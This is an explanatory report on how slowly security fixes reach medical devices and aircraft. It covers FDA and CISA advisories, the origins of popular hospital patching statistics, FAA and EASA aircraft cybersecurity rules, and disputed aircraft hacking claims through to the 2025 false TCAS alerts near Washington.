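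In March 2020, the FDA announced SweynTooth, a family of flaws in Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link for small battery-powered devices. An attacker had to be within radio range to exploit them. AHA's *FDA warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in medical devices* gave pacemakers, glucose monitors and ultrasound equipment as examples of devices that might have them. Manufacturers were still working out which of their products had the flaws. Some chip makers had already released patches, but device makers still had to build the fixes into their own firmware, test them and distribute them before patients were protected.

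On 17 August 2021 the FDA warned about older versions of BlackBerry's QNX, an operating system for equipment that has to respond within a fixed time. Some medical devices use it, and so do some machines that make drugs and medical devices. Again, manufacturers were still checking their products when the alert came out. The FDA had told them how to reduce the risk, but it had no single patch to offer hospitals. Four months later it issued a similar warning about a flaw in Log4j, a program that a huge range of software uses to record events. This time attackers were already exploiting the flaw widely in other industries, though the FDA knew of no confirmed harm involving medical devices.

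The Axeda flaws, announced in March 2022, were in software that lets a technician see and operate a device's screen over the internet. The FDA said many devices from several manufacturers used it and that every version was vulnerable. An attacker could take full control of the computer running the software. PTC, which owned the software, told device makers to upgrade to a corrected version. Remote support is one of the quickest ways to repair a device, so removing it could have slowed later patching.

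The FDA's list does not show how many manufacturers or devices were affected by flaws in any of these five components, when manufacturers finished checking their products, or how many devices they fixed. On response times, it shows only that the FDA published the QNX alert before manufacturers knew which products had the flaws. The AHA's account shows the same for SweynTooth.

RSA Conference, which organises security conferences, described in 2026 why such fixes reach users slowly. After a supplier releases a new version of a component, the device maker has to build it into a product and test it for safety. The hospital then has to find a time when it can spare the device, and sometimes a technician has to visit. The supplier's release can also be delayed. In one library used by electricity companies, fixes began to appear publicly on 8 May, but the release containing them and the advisory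 explaining them came out 76 days later. An attacker who read the code changes in the meantime could have recognised the flaw before users knew they needed the fix. Neither of the two advisories in the account reported any exploitation.

Old software versions can stay in use for years. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), a scan of medical imaging services on the internet, found 700 installations of one shared program that still had a flaw from 2022. The researchers could link only five addresses in their data to hospitals and several others to clinics, so the count is better evidence of how long old software stays online than of how many hospitals are exposed.

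### Why an SBOM helps, and what it leaves undone

An SBOM would have shortened the search in all of these cases. A hospital with one for every device could have searched for IPnet and listed the suspect models the same day, instead of waiting for dozens of manufacturers to reply. In 2016, only 2.13% of medical devices came with a description of their security features, according to *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps*, a review for readers outside the security field. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers to include an SBOM in applications for new connected devices.

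A software bill of materials (SBOM) has to be detailed enough to be useful. Suppliers had built IPnet into several operating systems, so an SBOM that named only the operating system would have missed it. Two manufacturers may also list the same component under different names, so a search for one name will miss the other. In April 2026 the FDA was still directing readers to new advice on this problem in a MITRE white paper.

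A device that contains a flawed component may not be at risk, because it may never use the faulty function. *CVE-LLM* (2024) explains that the manufacturer has to assess each component flaw separately for every product that contains the component, and studies how language models could automate these assessments. A company that used IPnet in 20 products would have had to make 220 assessments for the 11 URGENT/11 flaws alone. Sometimes a manufacturer concludes that a flaw poses no risk in a product and only has to tell its customers so.

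An SBOM also can't reveal flaws that nobody has found yet. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* found that vulnerabilities became public an average of 3.2 years after purchase. A hospital that checks the SBOM only at purchase will miss many of them, so someone has to keep comparing the SBOM with new advisories for as long as the device is in use.

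### When a patch is not enough

Even a hospital that finds a flaw immediately may be unable to remove it. CISA's December 2021 advisory covered a Fresenius Kabi infusion system with about 1,200 pumps that needed hardware changes. A software bill of materials (SBOM) would not have shown this, because it lists a device's software but does not record whether the hardware can run a safer version.

Christian Espinosa, who runs the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, says in Today's Medical Developments' *Why many existing medical devices fall short of the FDA's new cybersecurity* that one common reason for such limits is old hardware, which probably doesn't support modern encryption if regulators cleared the device 20 years ago. Whatever the reason in the Fresenius Kabi case, the company had to make replacement hardware and get it to each customer, which is harder than copying software. Every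 30 days of waiting would have added 36,000 device-days of exposure for any pumps that hospitals had not shielded.

Hospitals also have good reasons to hesitate before installing a patch. The safety organisation ECRI, in *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020), advised hospitals not to patch a medical device unless its manufacturer had specifically told them to. This protects patients from malfunctions, but it means that a Windows patch can reach a hospital's office computers long before it reaches its scanners. For many devices, only the manufacturer can install patches.

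A patch approved by the manufacturer still carries some risk. Andrew Carney told Hurley (2024), in *A pro explains how to UPGRADE patch management in healthcare*, that a hospital often has no evidence that a patch will work alongside its equipment from other companies. Carney manages UPGRADE, a patching programme at the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government research funder. The programme is meant to let hospitals test changes on a simulated copy of their network first.

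### Where the 53% figure comes from

Articles and speeches about this problem often state that 53% of connected hospital devices have a known critical flaw. The figure comes from Cynerio (2022), a company that sells security for hospital devices. It covers medical devices and "other IoT devices" (other connected hospital equipment), a much wider group than infusion pumps and monitors.

RFID Roundup's *More than half of hospitals’ connected medical devices and IoT platforms operate* (2022) described the sample as more than 10 million devices at over 300 hospitals and other health care facilities, in the United States and elsewhere, that already used Cynerio's product. That is an average of up to 33,000 devices per facility. Erik Decker estimated that all US hospitals together have 10 million connected devices, or about 1,700 for each of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals. Either Cynerio's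 customers were far larger than the average US hospital, or the company counted many more kinds of device, or both. Each explanation is a reason not to apply the 53% to medical devices in general.

Cynerio also had a commercial interest in the result. In *Visibility Is Not Enough*, which promoted the report, it argued that hospitals needed "actionable tools" to deal with threats, and it sells such tools. The count may still be right for the hospitals it covered, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated it.

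People dropped the figure's qualifications as they repeated it. In September 2022 the FBI cited it in *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities* (2022). The Record's *FBI warns of vulnerabilities in medical devices following several CISA alerts* correctly explained that the FBI was quoting security firms, but Healthcare Brew's *Cybersecurity concerns plague medical devices, even in 2025* (2025) credited the figure to the FBI. In June 2026 a Siemens Healthineers announcement, published by Hodson (2026), stated that 53% of "all hospital equipment" currently had critical vulnerabilities. The measurement was more than four years old by then and had covered only equipment with a network connection.

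Other counts give much lower shares, mainly because they use a stricter definition:

| Where the figure appears | Devices counted | Type of flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynerio | Medical and other connected devices in hospitals | Known and critical | 53% |
| Hurley, from a report by the security company Claroty | Medical devices, including imaging and surgical equipment | Known and exploited | 23% |
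| HIT Consultant | More than 1.5 million patient-connected devices | Known and exploited | About 8% |

A flaw counts as exploited if someone has used it in a real attack, even if the attack did not involve a medical device. The lower figures are probably more useful for deciding what to patch first, because attackers use only some of the flaws with a critical score. They are less useful for predicting what AI cyber agents could exploit, since a flaw that nobody has bothered to use may become easy to use. None of the three figures measures how many of the devices an attacker could reach.

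### Where the 491-day figure comes from

The other popular statistic, that hospitals take 491 days on average to apply critical updates, is harder to trace. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage applied it to critical security updates for hospital equipment in *Operation Patchlight*, which links to a 2024 ARPA-H presentation that is probably his source. Siemens Healthineers then cited Brundage's essay for the figure when it announced a $6.9 million project that ARPA-H is funding.

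US officials have described the figure differently. In August 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health, said it was the time it takes to patch a vulnerability in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was the average time to patch software. Hospital software includes email and billing systems, which are much easier to patch than a pump.

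Neither official said who had measured the 491 days, at which hospitals or on which devices. It is also unclear when the count began. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), a study of the health sector, divides patching into detecting, retrieving, assessing, installing and verifying a patch. The 491 days would include the months the manufacturer spent writing the fix if the count began when a flaw became public, but only the hospital's part of the process if it began when the patch arrived.

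An average can also hide large differences between devices. If a hospital patches 90 of its 100 devices in 60 days and the other 10 after 4,370 days, or almost twelve years, the average is 491 days. That hospital needs to replace or isolate ten old devices. A hospital that takes 491 days to patch each device would benefit more from faster testing and installation. Devices that never receive a patch have no patching time, so an average may leave out the worst cases.

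Vicarius, which sells patching software, gives a much lower figure of 194 days for a critical vulnerability in health care. ARPA-H itself is more cautious on its website, which says that health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale. Carney also spoke of "a year plus". Many devices probably do wait that long, but no public evidence justifies a figure as exact as 491 days. ARPA-H does not sell a product, but it has a programme to justify, and Siemens Healthineers has a contract under that programme.

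### Known harm and undetected harm

The FDA has better records of flaws than of attacks. *Medical Device Cybersecurity*, its undated summary of its security team's first ten years, lists 479 vulnerabilities that the FDA and its partners identified and acted on, 68 cybersecurity-related recalls, 17 safety alerts and 13 incidents that the FDA managed. These totals don't show how often a flaw leads to a recall or an attack, because one alert may cover many flaws, as the URGENT/11 alert did, and because the FDA doesn't define an incident.

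*Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* counts 18 safety communications up to January 2025, four from before 2018 and 14 since. The paper takes this increase as a sign that vulnerabilities are becoming more common. The increase could also be because more researchers were looking for them, and only one of the 14 came after September 2022. The paper classes about 94% of the flaws as high-risk because they allowed unauthorised remote access. But "remote" covers very different situations, from an attacker standing near a patient's pacemaker to one elsewhere on a hospital's network.

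The FDA says it knows of no patient harmed and no device in clinical use deliberately targeted. That can be consistent with the 13 incidents if, for example, they included ransomware that reached a device by accident. But the FDA's statement covers only the cases on its list of alerts, and it depends on someone noticing and reporting an attack.

An attack on a medical device would often leave little for staff to notice. CISA (2025) examined the firmware of one patient monitor and found that it lacked critical logs, the records that investigators use to reconstruct what happened. A hidden function could also overwrite files on the monitor, and the hospital would not know what software was then running. Even when a device plainly fails, an ordinary fault is a more likely explanation than hacking. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found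 that software failures were the leading cause of medical device failures in recall and adverse-event records. If an attack made a pump deliver the wrong dose, the report could end up among thousands about ordinary faults.

How much this weakens the FDA's reassurance depends on the kind of attack. Suppose hospitals recognise only one in 20 attacks that subtly change a single patient's treatment. Ten such attacks would then all go unrecognised about 60% of the time. If hospitals recognise nine in ten attacks that shut down a whole ward's equipment, two such attacks would both go unrecognised only 1% of the time. These detection rates are invented, but they show why the lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that nobody has openly disabled large numbers of devices, but poor evidence about quiet attacks on individuals. It is also poor evidence about future attacks of either kind.

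Some surveys appear to contradict the FDA. Censinet cites a 2026 report by RunSafe Security, another security company, in which 80% of organisations affected by attacks on medical devices reported moderate or significant effects on patient care. The figure covers only organisations that said they had suffered such an attack, so it doesn't show how common the attacks are. Respondents may also have counted ransomware that disabled medical devices along with everything else on the network.

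Attacks on hospital systems have a much clearer record of harm than attacks on devices. Wirth, a security specialist, told 24x7, a magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment, about two deaths linked to ransomware. One followed an outage at a pathology services provider in Britain. The other was in the United States, where communication delays during an attack on a hospital contributed to an infant's death some months later.

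An attack on a manufacturer can also disrupt care without anyone tampering with a device. On 25 August 2026, Boston Scientific discovered a cyberattack that affected its ability to make products and ship orders (Zipp, 2026, *Boston Scientific says cyberattack has disrupted product manufacturing*). The attack also disrupted the company's remote monitoring services. According to the AHA, Boston Scientific announced on 8 September that it had resolved that disruption.

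## 2008 to 2026: aircraft software, its certification and its updates

Hospitals connected pumps and monitors that had once worked alone, and regulators wrote most of the security rules afterwards. Airliners went through a similar change, but the FAA set security conditions for the Boeing 787 more than three years before it carried its first passengers. The conditions took effect on 28 January 2008, the year Halperin's team published its work on the defibrillator.

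### Three networks in one aircraft

In those conditions, the FAA (2007) divided the 787's computers into three domains. Computers in the aircraft control domain fly and navigate the aircraft. The airline information domain supports the airline's business and administrative work, though the FAA noted that it also performs some functions needed for safe operation. The passenger domain provides entertainment and internet access.

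Designers keep these domains apart by leaving out connections between them or strictly limiting what can cross. For example, a moving map on a passenger's screen needs the aircraft's position, so the control domain has to send that out, but it does not need to accept anything in return.

Older airliners mostly have separate computers for separate jobs, joined by wires that carry data in one direction from a fixed sender to fixed receivers. Mechanics update the software by loading it on board or swapping the whole unit. An outsider therefore has few ways in, even though nobody designed the computers to resist attack. On the 787, many functions share computers and a data network, and an airline can send new software to the aircraft electronically. The FAA wrote that the design might open two "previously isolated" domains to outside connections such as satellite links and the internet.

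The connections that can make an aircraft easier to attack can also make it easier to repair. An airline can send software to a connected fleet much faster than it can ship replacement computers, but it then has to secure the delivery.

An airliner's age is a poor guide to its exposure unless one also knows what its owners have added. In June 2026, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) set security requirements for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200, which first carried passengers in 1983. The modification would connect the aircraft's "previously isolated" electronics to sources such as airline networks and satellite services. The Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* covers a similar change to older Boeing 747-400s.

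The FAA's 757 document says elsewhere that the critical domains previously had "very limited connectivity" with outside networks, so "isolated" here does not mean completely disconnected.

### What safety certification tests

Most airliner software follows a safety standard called DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. The levels range from no effect on safety to loss of the aircraft, and developers have to produce the most evidence for software at the highest level.

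They have to trace the code back to written requirements and show that the tests exercise it thoroughly. At the top level, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a warning should come on only if a door is open and the engines are running. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations.

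This method is good at finding software that departs from its requirements, but it is not designed to identify who sent a command. If someone forged a signal that the door was closed, warning software that had passed every test could still stay silent, because silence would meet its requirements.

Safety engineers also calculate how often equipment will fail. Regulators generally expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Designers meet this target by installing several computers, so that one can take over if another fails. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that affects both computers, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours.

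An attacker who knows a flaw in both computers is a shared cause of failure, and because attacks are not random, no failure rate can describe the danger. Using two different designs helps, because a flaw in one may not exist in the other. But designers introduced that practice to deal with mistakes, and the standard calculation does not count any protection it gives against an intruder. The FAA acknowledged the gap in 2007, when it wrote that its regulations and safety assessment methods "do not address potential security vulnerabilities" from unauthorised outside access.

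### One set of conditions per aircraft

The FAA filled the gap with special conditions, which are rules for a particular design with a feature the ordinary rules do not cover. Since the 787, it has applied security conditions to every new large airliner and to relevant changes to older ones. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2013), for example, covered several versions of the Boeing 777.

When the FAA issued the 787 conditions, it discussed comments from only one company, Airbus, which could expect similar conditions for its own aircraft. Airbus objected that a duty to "ensure" protection could mean that no weakness was acceptable. It argued that threats change so quickly that a manufacturer could prove such protection for an aircraft's whole life only by giving the aircraft no outside connections. Airbus also asked when a risk would count as mitigated. The draft seemed to borrow the wording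 of a safety category that allows about one failure in 100,000 hours, and Airbus doubted that such a rate made sense for attacks.

These were good objections, and the FAA only partly answered them. It agreed that Boeing should analyse threats as well as failures, and said it might have to judge remaining weaknesses case by case. It had also written detailed guidance, but only for the 787. The FAA made small changes to the wording and kept the requirement to ensure protection.

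GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the current process. The company seeking approval proposes how it will meet the conditions and gives the FAA a risk assessment. FAA engineers review the aircraft's network and decide how the company must deal with each risk. The company then tests the protections on a prototype, using an FAA-approved test plan.

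Some protections depend on what the airline does after delivery, such as controlling who can load software. In these cases the airline must run an aircraft network security programme, monitored by the FAA, with procedures for controlling access and responding to incidents. The programme is required only for aircraft whose special conditions call for action by the operator, so an older airliner that never needed such conditions does not need one.

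The conditions are short. Those for the modified 757 have three requirements: protect the electronics from unauthorised outside access, assess the threats and deal with them, and give the operator procedures for keeping the protection working. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), the FAA typically puts the technical detail in a separate document on how to comply. Outsiders can read the FAA's requirements but learn little from them about how well a given aircraft is protected.

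### A common standard, and Europe's rules

In August 2014, RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published DO-326A. Manufacturers can use its process on any aircraft to answer Airbus's question about when a risk is mitigated. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same process as ED-202A.

The standard adds a security process to the safety process. A manufacturer first defines what it is protecting and where data can enter. It then assesses what an attacker could cause, how severe the effect would be and how likely a successful attack is. It adds protection, tests it and gives the regulator the evidence. Companion standards describe the methods in more detail and cover how to maintain security after delivery. Severity still matters most, as in safety work, but the manufacturer has to assume that someone is trying to cause the failure.

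The FAA accepts DO-326A as a way to comply with special conditions, though the standard is not binding by itself. Manufacturers asked to use it because following a published standard is easier than negotiating a new method for each project.

A working group of US and international experts recommended in August 2016 that regulators write these requirements into their general rules. EASA did so in July 2020. Its product rules cover large airliners, small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. They apply when a manufacturer seeks approval for a new design or a relevant change, so EASA can check security before the aircraft flies. They do not require anyone to redesign an aircraft already in service.

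EASA's Part-IS rules, by contrast, apply to organisations. They have covered airports and companies that design or build aircraft since October 2025, and airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and others since February 2026. Each organisation must identify the information security risks that could affect flight safety, reduce them, watch for incidents and report serious ones to its authority within 72 hours.

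Part-IS therefore reaches old aircraft indirectly. A European airline that flies a 30-year-old airliner has to consider, for example, who can tamper with its mechanics' laptops, but it does not have to replace a flight computer that cannot check whether its software is genuine. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether they have reduced the number of successful attacks.

US cybersecurity rules for aviation organisations do not cover the aircraft themselves. In March 2023, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees airport and airline security, ordered certain airlines and airports to protect their critical computer systems. GAO reports that the order confused some companies, which had assumed that the FAA was responsible for such rules. In February 2024, TSA clarified that the order excludes anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness. Later that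 year, Congress gave the FAA sole authority over the cybersecurity of civil aircraft.

### The FAA's proposal is not known to be final

The FAA took eight years to turn the working group's advice into a proposed rule, although Congress had told it in 2018 at least to consider one. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (21 August 2024) called the existing airworthiness rules "inadequate and inappropriate" for the vulnerabilities that come with more connections. It proposed standard security requirements for large airliners, their engines and their propellers. Applicants would have to identify the risks from deliberate electronic interference, reduce them as far as safety requires, and write instructions for maintaining the protection.

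The proposal was still not final in July 2026, when a GAO report described what it would do "if finalized in its current state". That report is the latest firm evidence of the proposal's status. On 1 June, Chemical Facility Security News had noted that the FAA had not sent a final version to the White House budget office. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's list of rules under review there in late October, does not include it either. But the list is weak evidence, because the FAA classed the proposal as "not significant", and such rules can usually skip that review.

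The delay probably makes little difference to the protection of new airliners, since the FAA wrote that the proposal would apply the same substantive requirements as the special conditions. The main benefit would be less paperwork. The FAA issued 68 sets of security conditions from 2013 through 2022, at an average cost to the agency of $13,498 each, and expected the proposal to save it about $92,000 a year. It did not have enough information to estimate manufacturers' savings, which may be larger because they would no longer have to meet different American and European requirements.

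The proposal would not affect an aircraft that is already flying until someone asked to modify it. A company that wanted to connect an old airliner's flight computers to outside networks would have to meet the new requirements, but it already has to meet special conditions. The proposal leaves out small aeroplanes and helicopters because the FAA considers the existing rules sufficient for them, although EASA included both.

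| Measure | Who has to comply | Effect on an airliner already flying and not modified |
|---|---|---|
| FAA special conditions | Companies seeking approval for a new or changed design | None |
| EASA product rules | Companies seeking approval for a new or changed design | None |
| FAA 2024 proposal | Companies seeking approval for a new or changed design | None |
| Part-IS | European airlines, manufacturers, maintenance companies and others | Better protection around the aircraft |
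| Airworthiness directive | Owners and operators | Can require a change or stop flights |

According to GAO, a 2024 law requires the FAA to set a process and timeline for regularly screening aircraft software and equipment for signs of compromise. The screening could cover aircraft already in service, since regular checks would make sense mainly for them.

### Three disputed claims

GAO reports no successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems that control, monitor and operate an aircraft. The FAA's safety monitoring received three reports of cyber-related problems, but officials did not find that any was deliberate. Public debate has instead been about tests and analyses, mostly about how far each result can be generalized.

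The first case involved an old Boeing 757 that the US Department of Homeland Security had acquired for testing. Robert Hickey, who led the work, told a conference in November 2017 that the team had received the parked aircraft on 19 September 2016 and broken into its systems two days later. He called it a "remote, non-cooperative" penetration, meaning nobody on the team had touched the aircraft and no insider had helped. He said the team had used radio communications, but the details were classified.

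Boeing had observed the test and received a briefing on the results. It said it firmly believed the test had not identified any cyber vulnerability in the 757 or any other Boeing aircraft.

Hickey said the team was able to establish a presence on a system aboard the aircraft. He did not say publicly which system, or that the team could have affected the controls. Many news reports nevertheless treated the test as proof that someone could hack an airliner in flight. Hickey and Boeing could both be right if, for example, the team got into equipment that Boeing had not supplied, or that had no influence on flight. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without the classified results. The test is still a reason not to assume that an older airliner is safe just because its designers did not connect it to the internet.

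The 787 dispute had more public evidence. In 2018, Ruben Santamarta of the security company IOActive found 787 software on a Boeing server that anyone could reach. He analysed the code and, at a security conference in August 2019, reported several memory-handling flaws in a computer that supports the crew and maintenance staff. Flaws of this type are common and can let an attacker run unauthorised commands. He argued that an attacker might be able to use that computer to reach more critical systems.

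Boeing replied that it had tested the scenarios with its partners, in laboratories and on an aircraft, and that other defences in the 787's network blocked them. It also said that IOActive had looked at only one part of the network and had no access to the full system. The FAA told *Wired* that it was satisfied with Boeing's assessment.

Santamarta had good evidence of errors in the code, but he did not have a 787 and acknowledged that he could not say whether the flaws would let anyone affect the flight controls. Boeing had a 787, so its tests deserve more weight on that question, but it did not publish them and had an obvious interest in the result. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told *Wired* that dismissing a flaw because other protections would stop an attacker has a bad history in computer security. He is right about the history, but layers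 of protection are also the main reason a single coding error does not normally endanger an aircraft.

An AI cyber agent can read leaked code far faster than one researcher, but it would have the same difficulty as Santamarta in finding out what a flaw does on a complete aircraft with its other defences running.

The third claim, about small aircraft, came in an alert that CISA published on 30 July 2019, based on research by Patrick Kiley of the security company Rapid7. Kiley had examined two manufacturers' avionics on a bench. The components communicated over a type of data network also common in cars, and they accepted messages without checking the sender. Someone who attached a device to the network could make the instruments show false engine readings, altitude, airspeed or attitude (the angle of the aircraft relative to the horizon). CISA warned that a pilot relying on the instruments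 might be unable to tell false readings from real ones.

An attacker would first need physical access to the aircraft. The FAA considered unrestricted access unlikely, but called the alert an important reminder to stay vigilant. Owners of small aircraft could do little except control who gets near the aircraft, because adding a check on the sender would mean redesigning the equipment.

Kiley demonstrated false readings on a bench, and the possible loss of control in flight was an inference. That inference is more reasonable than those in the other two cases, since pilots flying in cloud depend on their instruments. But a person who can open up an aircraft can also sabotage it in simpler ways, and the research did not show that an attacker could falsify readings from a distance. The weakness would be more serious if someone connected such a network to a wireless device.

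### Restarting the 787 and updating the A320

Aviation authorities have ordered several urgent corrections to flight software. None of those below was a response to an attack, but they show how quickly a change can reach aircraft in service.

| Order | Fault | Required action | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 787, 2015 | All generator control units could shut down together after 248 days of continuous power | Switch the power off and on | Every 120 days or sooner |
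| 787, 2016 | All three flight control modules could reset together after 22 days of continuous power | Switch the power off and on | Every 21 days or sooner |
| 787, 2020 | A check for outdated data could stop working after 51 days of continuous power | Switch the power off and on | Every 25 days or sooner |
| A320 family, 2025 | Intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the elevator aileron computer | Modify or replace the computer | Before the next flight |

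Boeing found the 2015 fault in laboratory testing. The FAA explained that a software counter in the generator control units would overflow, or pass the largest number it could hold. The units would then go into a protective mode, and the aircraft could lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The directive covered 28 US aircraft.

The 248-day figure fits a common type of counter that holds values up to about 2.1 billion. If it counts hundredths of a second, it runs out after 2,147,483,648 ÷ (100 × 86,400) = 248.6 days. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the FAA did not publish that detail.

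Having several generator control units would not have helped, because they ran the same software and had usually been switched on at the same time. The same was true of the three flight control modules. In both cases one fault could disable every unit at once, and it got through a demanding certification process. An attacker might find a similar flaw and would not have to wait 248 days for it to cause a failure.

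Switching the power off and on was cheap and needed no new software, so airlines could start at once while Boeing worked on a permanent fix. A restart would be a poor defence against an attacker, because it resets a counter but does not remove a security flaw, and someone who has used the flaw once can use it again.

The A320 action was much larger and involved changing the aircraft themselves. On 1 December 2025, three days after EASA's order, Airbus announced that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the modification. Even Abbott's self-installing transmitter patch, the fastest of the medical fixes, took weeks to reach most patients.

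According to early press reports, about 900 to 1,000 older A320s needed new hardware, not just the earlier software. Later reports suggested a lower figure, and Airbus gave none in its statement of 1 December. By then, the hardware shortage can't have kept more than 100 aircraft waiting.

This speed was possible because unmodified aircraft could not carry passengers, so each hour of delay cost the airline money. Airlines also knew exactly which computers they had and employed mechanics qualified to change them. A hospital that receives an advisory about a pump often has none of these advantages.

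The most important reason, though, was that the fix already existed. The older software had passed certification and had flown for years. To fix a newly discovered security flaw, the manufacturer would have to write new code, check that it did not disturb the flight controls, and get it approved. Going back to an earlier version would help only if the latest update had introduced the flaw. The A320 action is strong evidence that airlines can install a finished fix within days, but it does not show how long a manufacturer would need to produce one.

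Even in this case, installing the fix took less time than the steps before it. If all 6,000 aircraft had the fault and were in service throughout the 29 days between the JetBlue event and EASA's order, they accumulated 174,000 aircraft-days of exposure before anyone had to act. The three days afterwards added much less. If AI cyber agents shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working exploit, investigating the flaw and writing the fix will be the steps that matter most for airliners.

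### A directive written to keep intruders out

Authorities have also used airworthiness directives to address a security weakness. On 15 January 2025, Canada's aviation authority ordered a fix to certain Bombardier business jets. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports that the FAA issued its own final rule on 17 February 2026. The rule requires locks on certain network connection points to prevent unauthorised use.

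The locks were a simple remedy that involved no change to flight software, yet the FAA's final rule came 398 days after the Canadian order. PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Airplane Wi-Fi Locks to Foil Sky-High Hackers* (2026), a summary of the rule, says owners had six months from 4 March 2026 to install them. Some may have acted much earlier, because the FAA had first sent an order directly to owners and operators.

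The slower timetable may have been reasonable, since an intruder would have to get to the connection point, whereas the A320 fault could occur on any flight during intense solar radiation and a similar event had already happened. But the case shows that regulators don't automatically treat a security flaw as an emergency. The A320 fix took airlines three days when they were not allowed to fly the aircraft until they had finished, whereas the owners of these jets were allowed to keep flying.

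## 2012 to 2026: aircraft radio links and maintenance connectors

The locks that the FAA ordered for the Bombardier jets keep strangers away from a physical connection, but nothing comparable protects the radio links that aircraft use to exchange messages with controllers and each other. Anyone within range who has suitable equipment can transmit, and the receiver usually cannot check who sent a message. Security researchers have warned publicly about false aircraft signals since at least 2012. For most of that time, the main doubt was whether such signals could be made to work outside a laboratory.

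### Why nobody has to prove who is sending

A message is authenticated if the receiver can check who sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. Banking websites authenticate messages with secret keys that only the genuine sender holds. Encryption is a separate protection that hides a message's content. It is sometimes unwanted in aviation, because nearby aircraft need to read each other's altitude.

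*You talkin' to me?*, by Smailes, Moser and colleagues, points out that air traffic control developed around voice radio, which has no built-in security. When engineers moved parts of the job to data messages, they worked hard on getting the messages through and much less on keeping impostors out. The collision-avoidance system dates from the 1980s, and *On a Collision Course*, by Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, says that even its newest versions were not designed with security in mind. An impostor once needed rare and costly equipment, but software-controlled radios, like the one Halperin's team used on the defibrillator in 2008, have made transmitting much easier.

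Adding authentication now would be slow. An airliner communicates with ground stations in every country it crosses and with every aircraft it meets, so countries would have to agree on a new message format before anyone could rely on it. They would also have to decide who issues the secret keys and how an aircraft recognises a key from abroad. Manufacturers would then have to build and certify the equipment, and airlines would have to install it.

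Upgrading only part of the world's fleet does little good. Suppose 80% of aircraft can authenticate their messages and aircraft meet at random. Both aircraft have the new equipment in only 64% of encounters (0.8 × 0.8). An upgraded aircraft that ignores unauthenticated messages loses its protection against colliding with the other 20% of aircraft, but if it accepts those messages, an attacker can send them too. In *Unknown Target*, a study of false collision alerts, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) identify this as a weakness of cryptographic fixes while old and new equipment are both in use.

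### A warning that pilots have to obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last protection against a mid-air collision. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, uses the replies to determine their altitude and distance, and tracks whether they are getting too close. It works independently of air traffic controllers, so it can still detect a potential collision when a controller makes a mistake.

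TCAS gives two levels of alert. A traffic advisory tells the pilots that another aircraft may become a danger. A resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instructions. This rule protects against collisions with real aircraft, but it also means that anyone who can create a convincing false aircraft can make a crew change altitude. Longo, Ratto and colleagues cite cases in which abrupt avoidance manoeuvres injured people on board.

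CISA (2025) released an advisory on TCAS on 21 January 2025, after researchers in Italy and Switzerland reported two flaws. Both are in the shared TCAS II standard, so no single manufacturer is at fault.

| | False aircraft | Loss of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible effect | An aircraft that does not exist appears on the display and may trigger a resolution advisory | TCAS stops giving resolution advisories |
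| Equipment affected | TCAS II up to version 7.1 | TCAS II with older transponders, the units that answer radio queries |
| Severity score | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Remedy | None available | A newer transponder, or ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II |

In *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, CISA wrote that someone could exploit the flaws in a laboratory, but only under "very specific conditions", and that this was unlikely elsewhere. It knew of no real attack that had used them. The available remedy requires new equipment on each affected aircraft, so it will take much longer than a software update.

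In its advisory, CISA called both flaws highly complex to exploit, but it rated the complexity as low when scoring the loss of instructions. It also wrote that nobody could exploit the flaws "remotely", which is easy to misunderstand because the scoring system it used counts an attacker within radio range as nearby. For an aircraft, that can mean someone on the ground some kilometres away who has never touched it.

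The attack therefore requires radio equipment, the engineering skill to make it work, and a position close to where aircraft fly, so software skills alone are not enough.

### False alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, 39 days after the advisory, crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport began receiving TCAS alerts about an aircraft that nobody could find. A month earlier, an Army helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

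Longo, Ratto and colleagues reconstructed the events from public recordings of radio conversations and from data that aircraft broadcast about their positions and alerts. Over three hours, ten aircraft received alerts. Eight received resolution advisories telling the crew to descend, and three broke off their landings. The alerts indicated another aircraft above them, typically about 370 metres away. No pilot saw one, though visibility was good enough for visual approaches, and controllers knew of no aircraft there.

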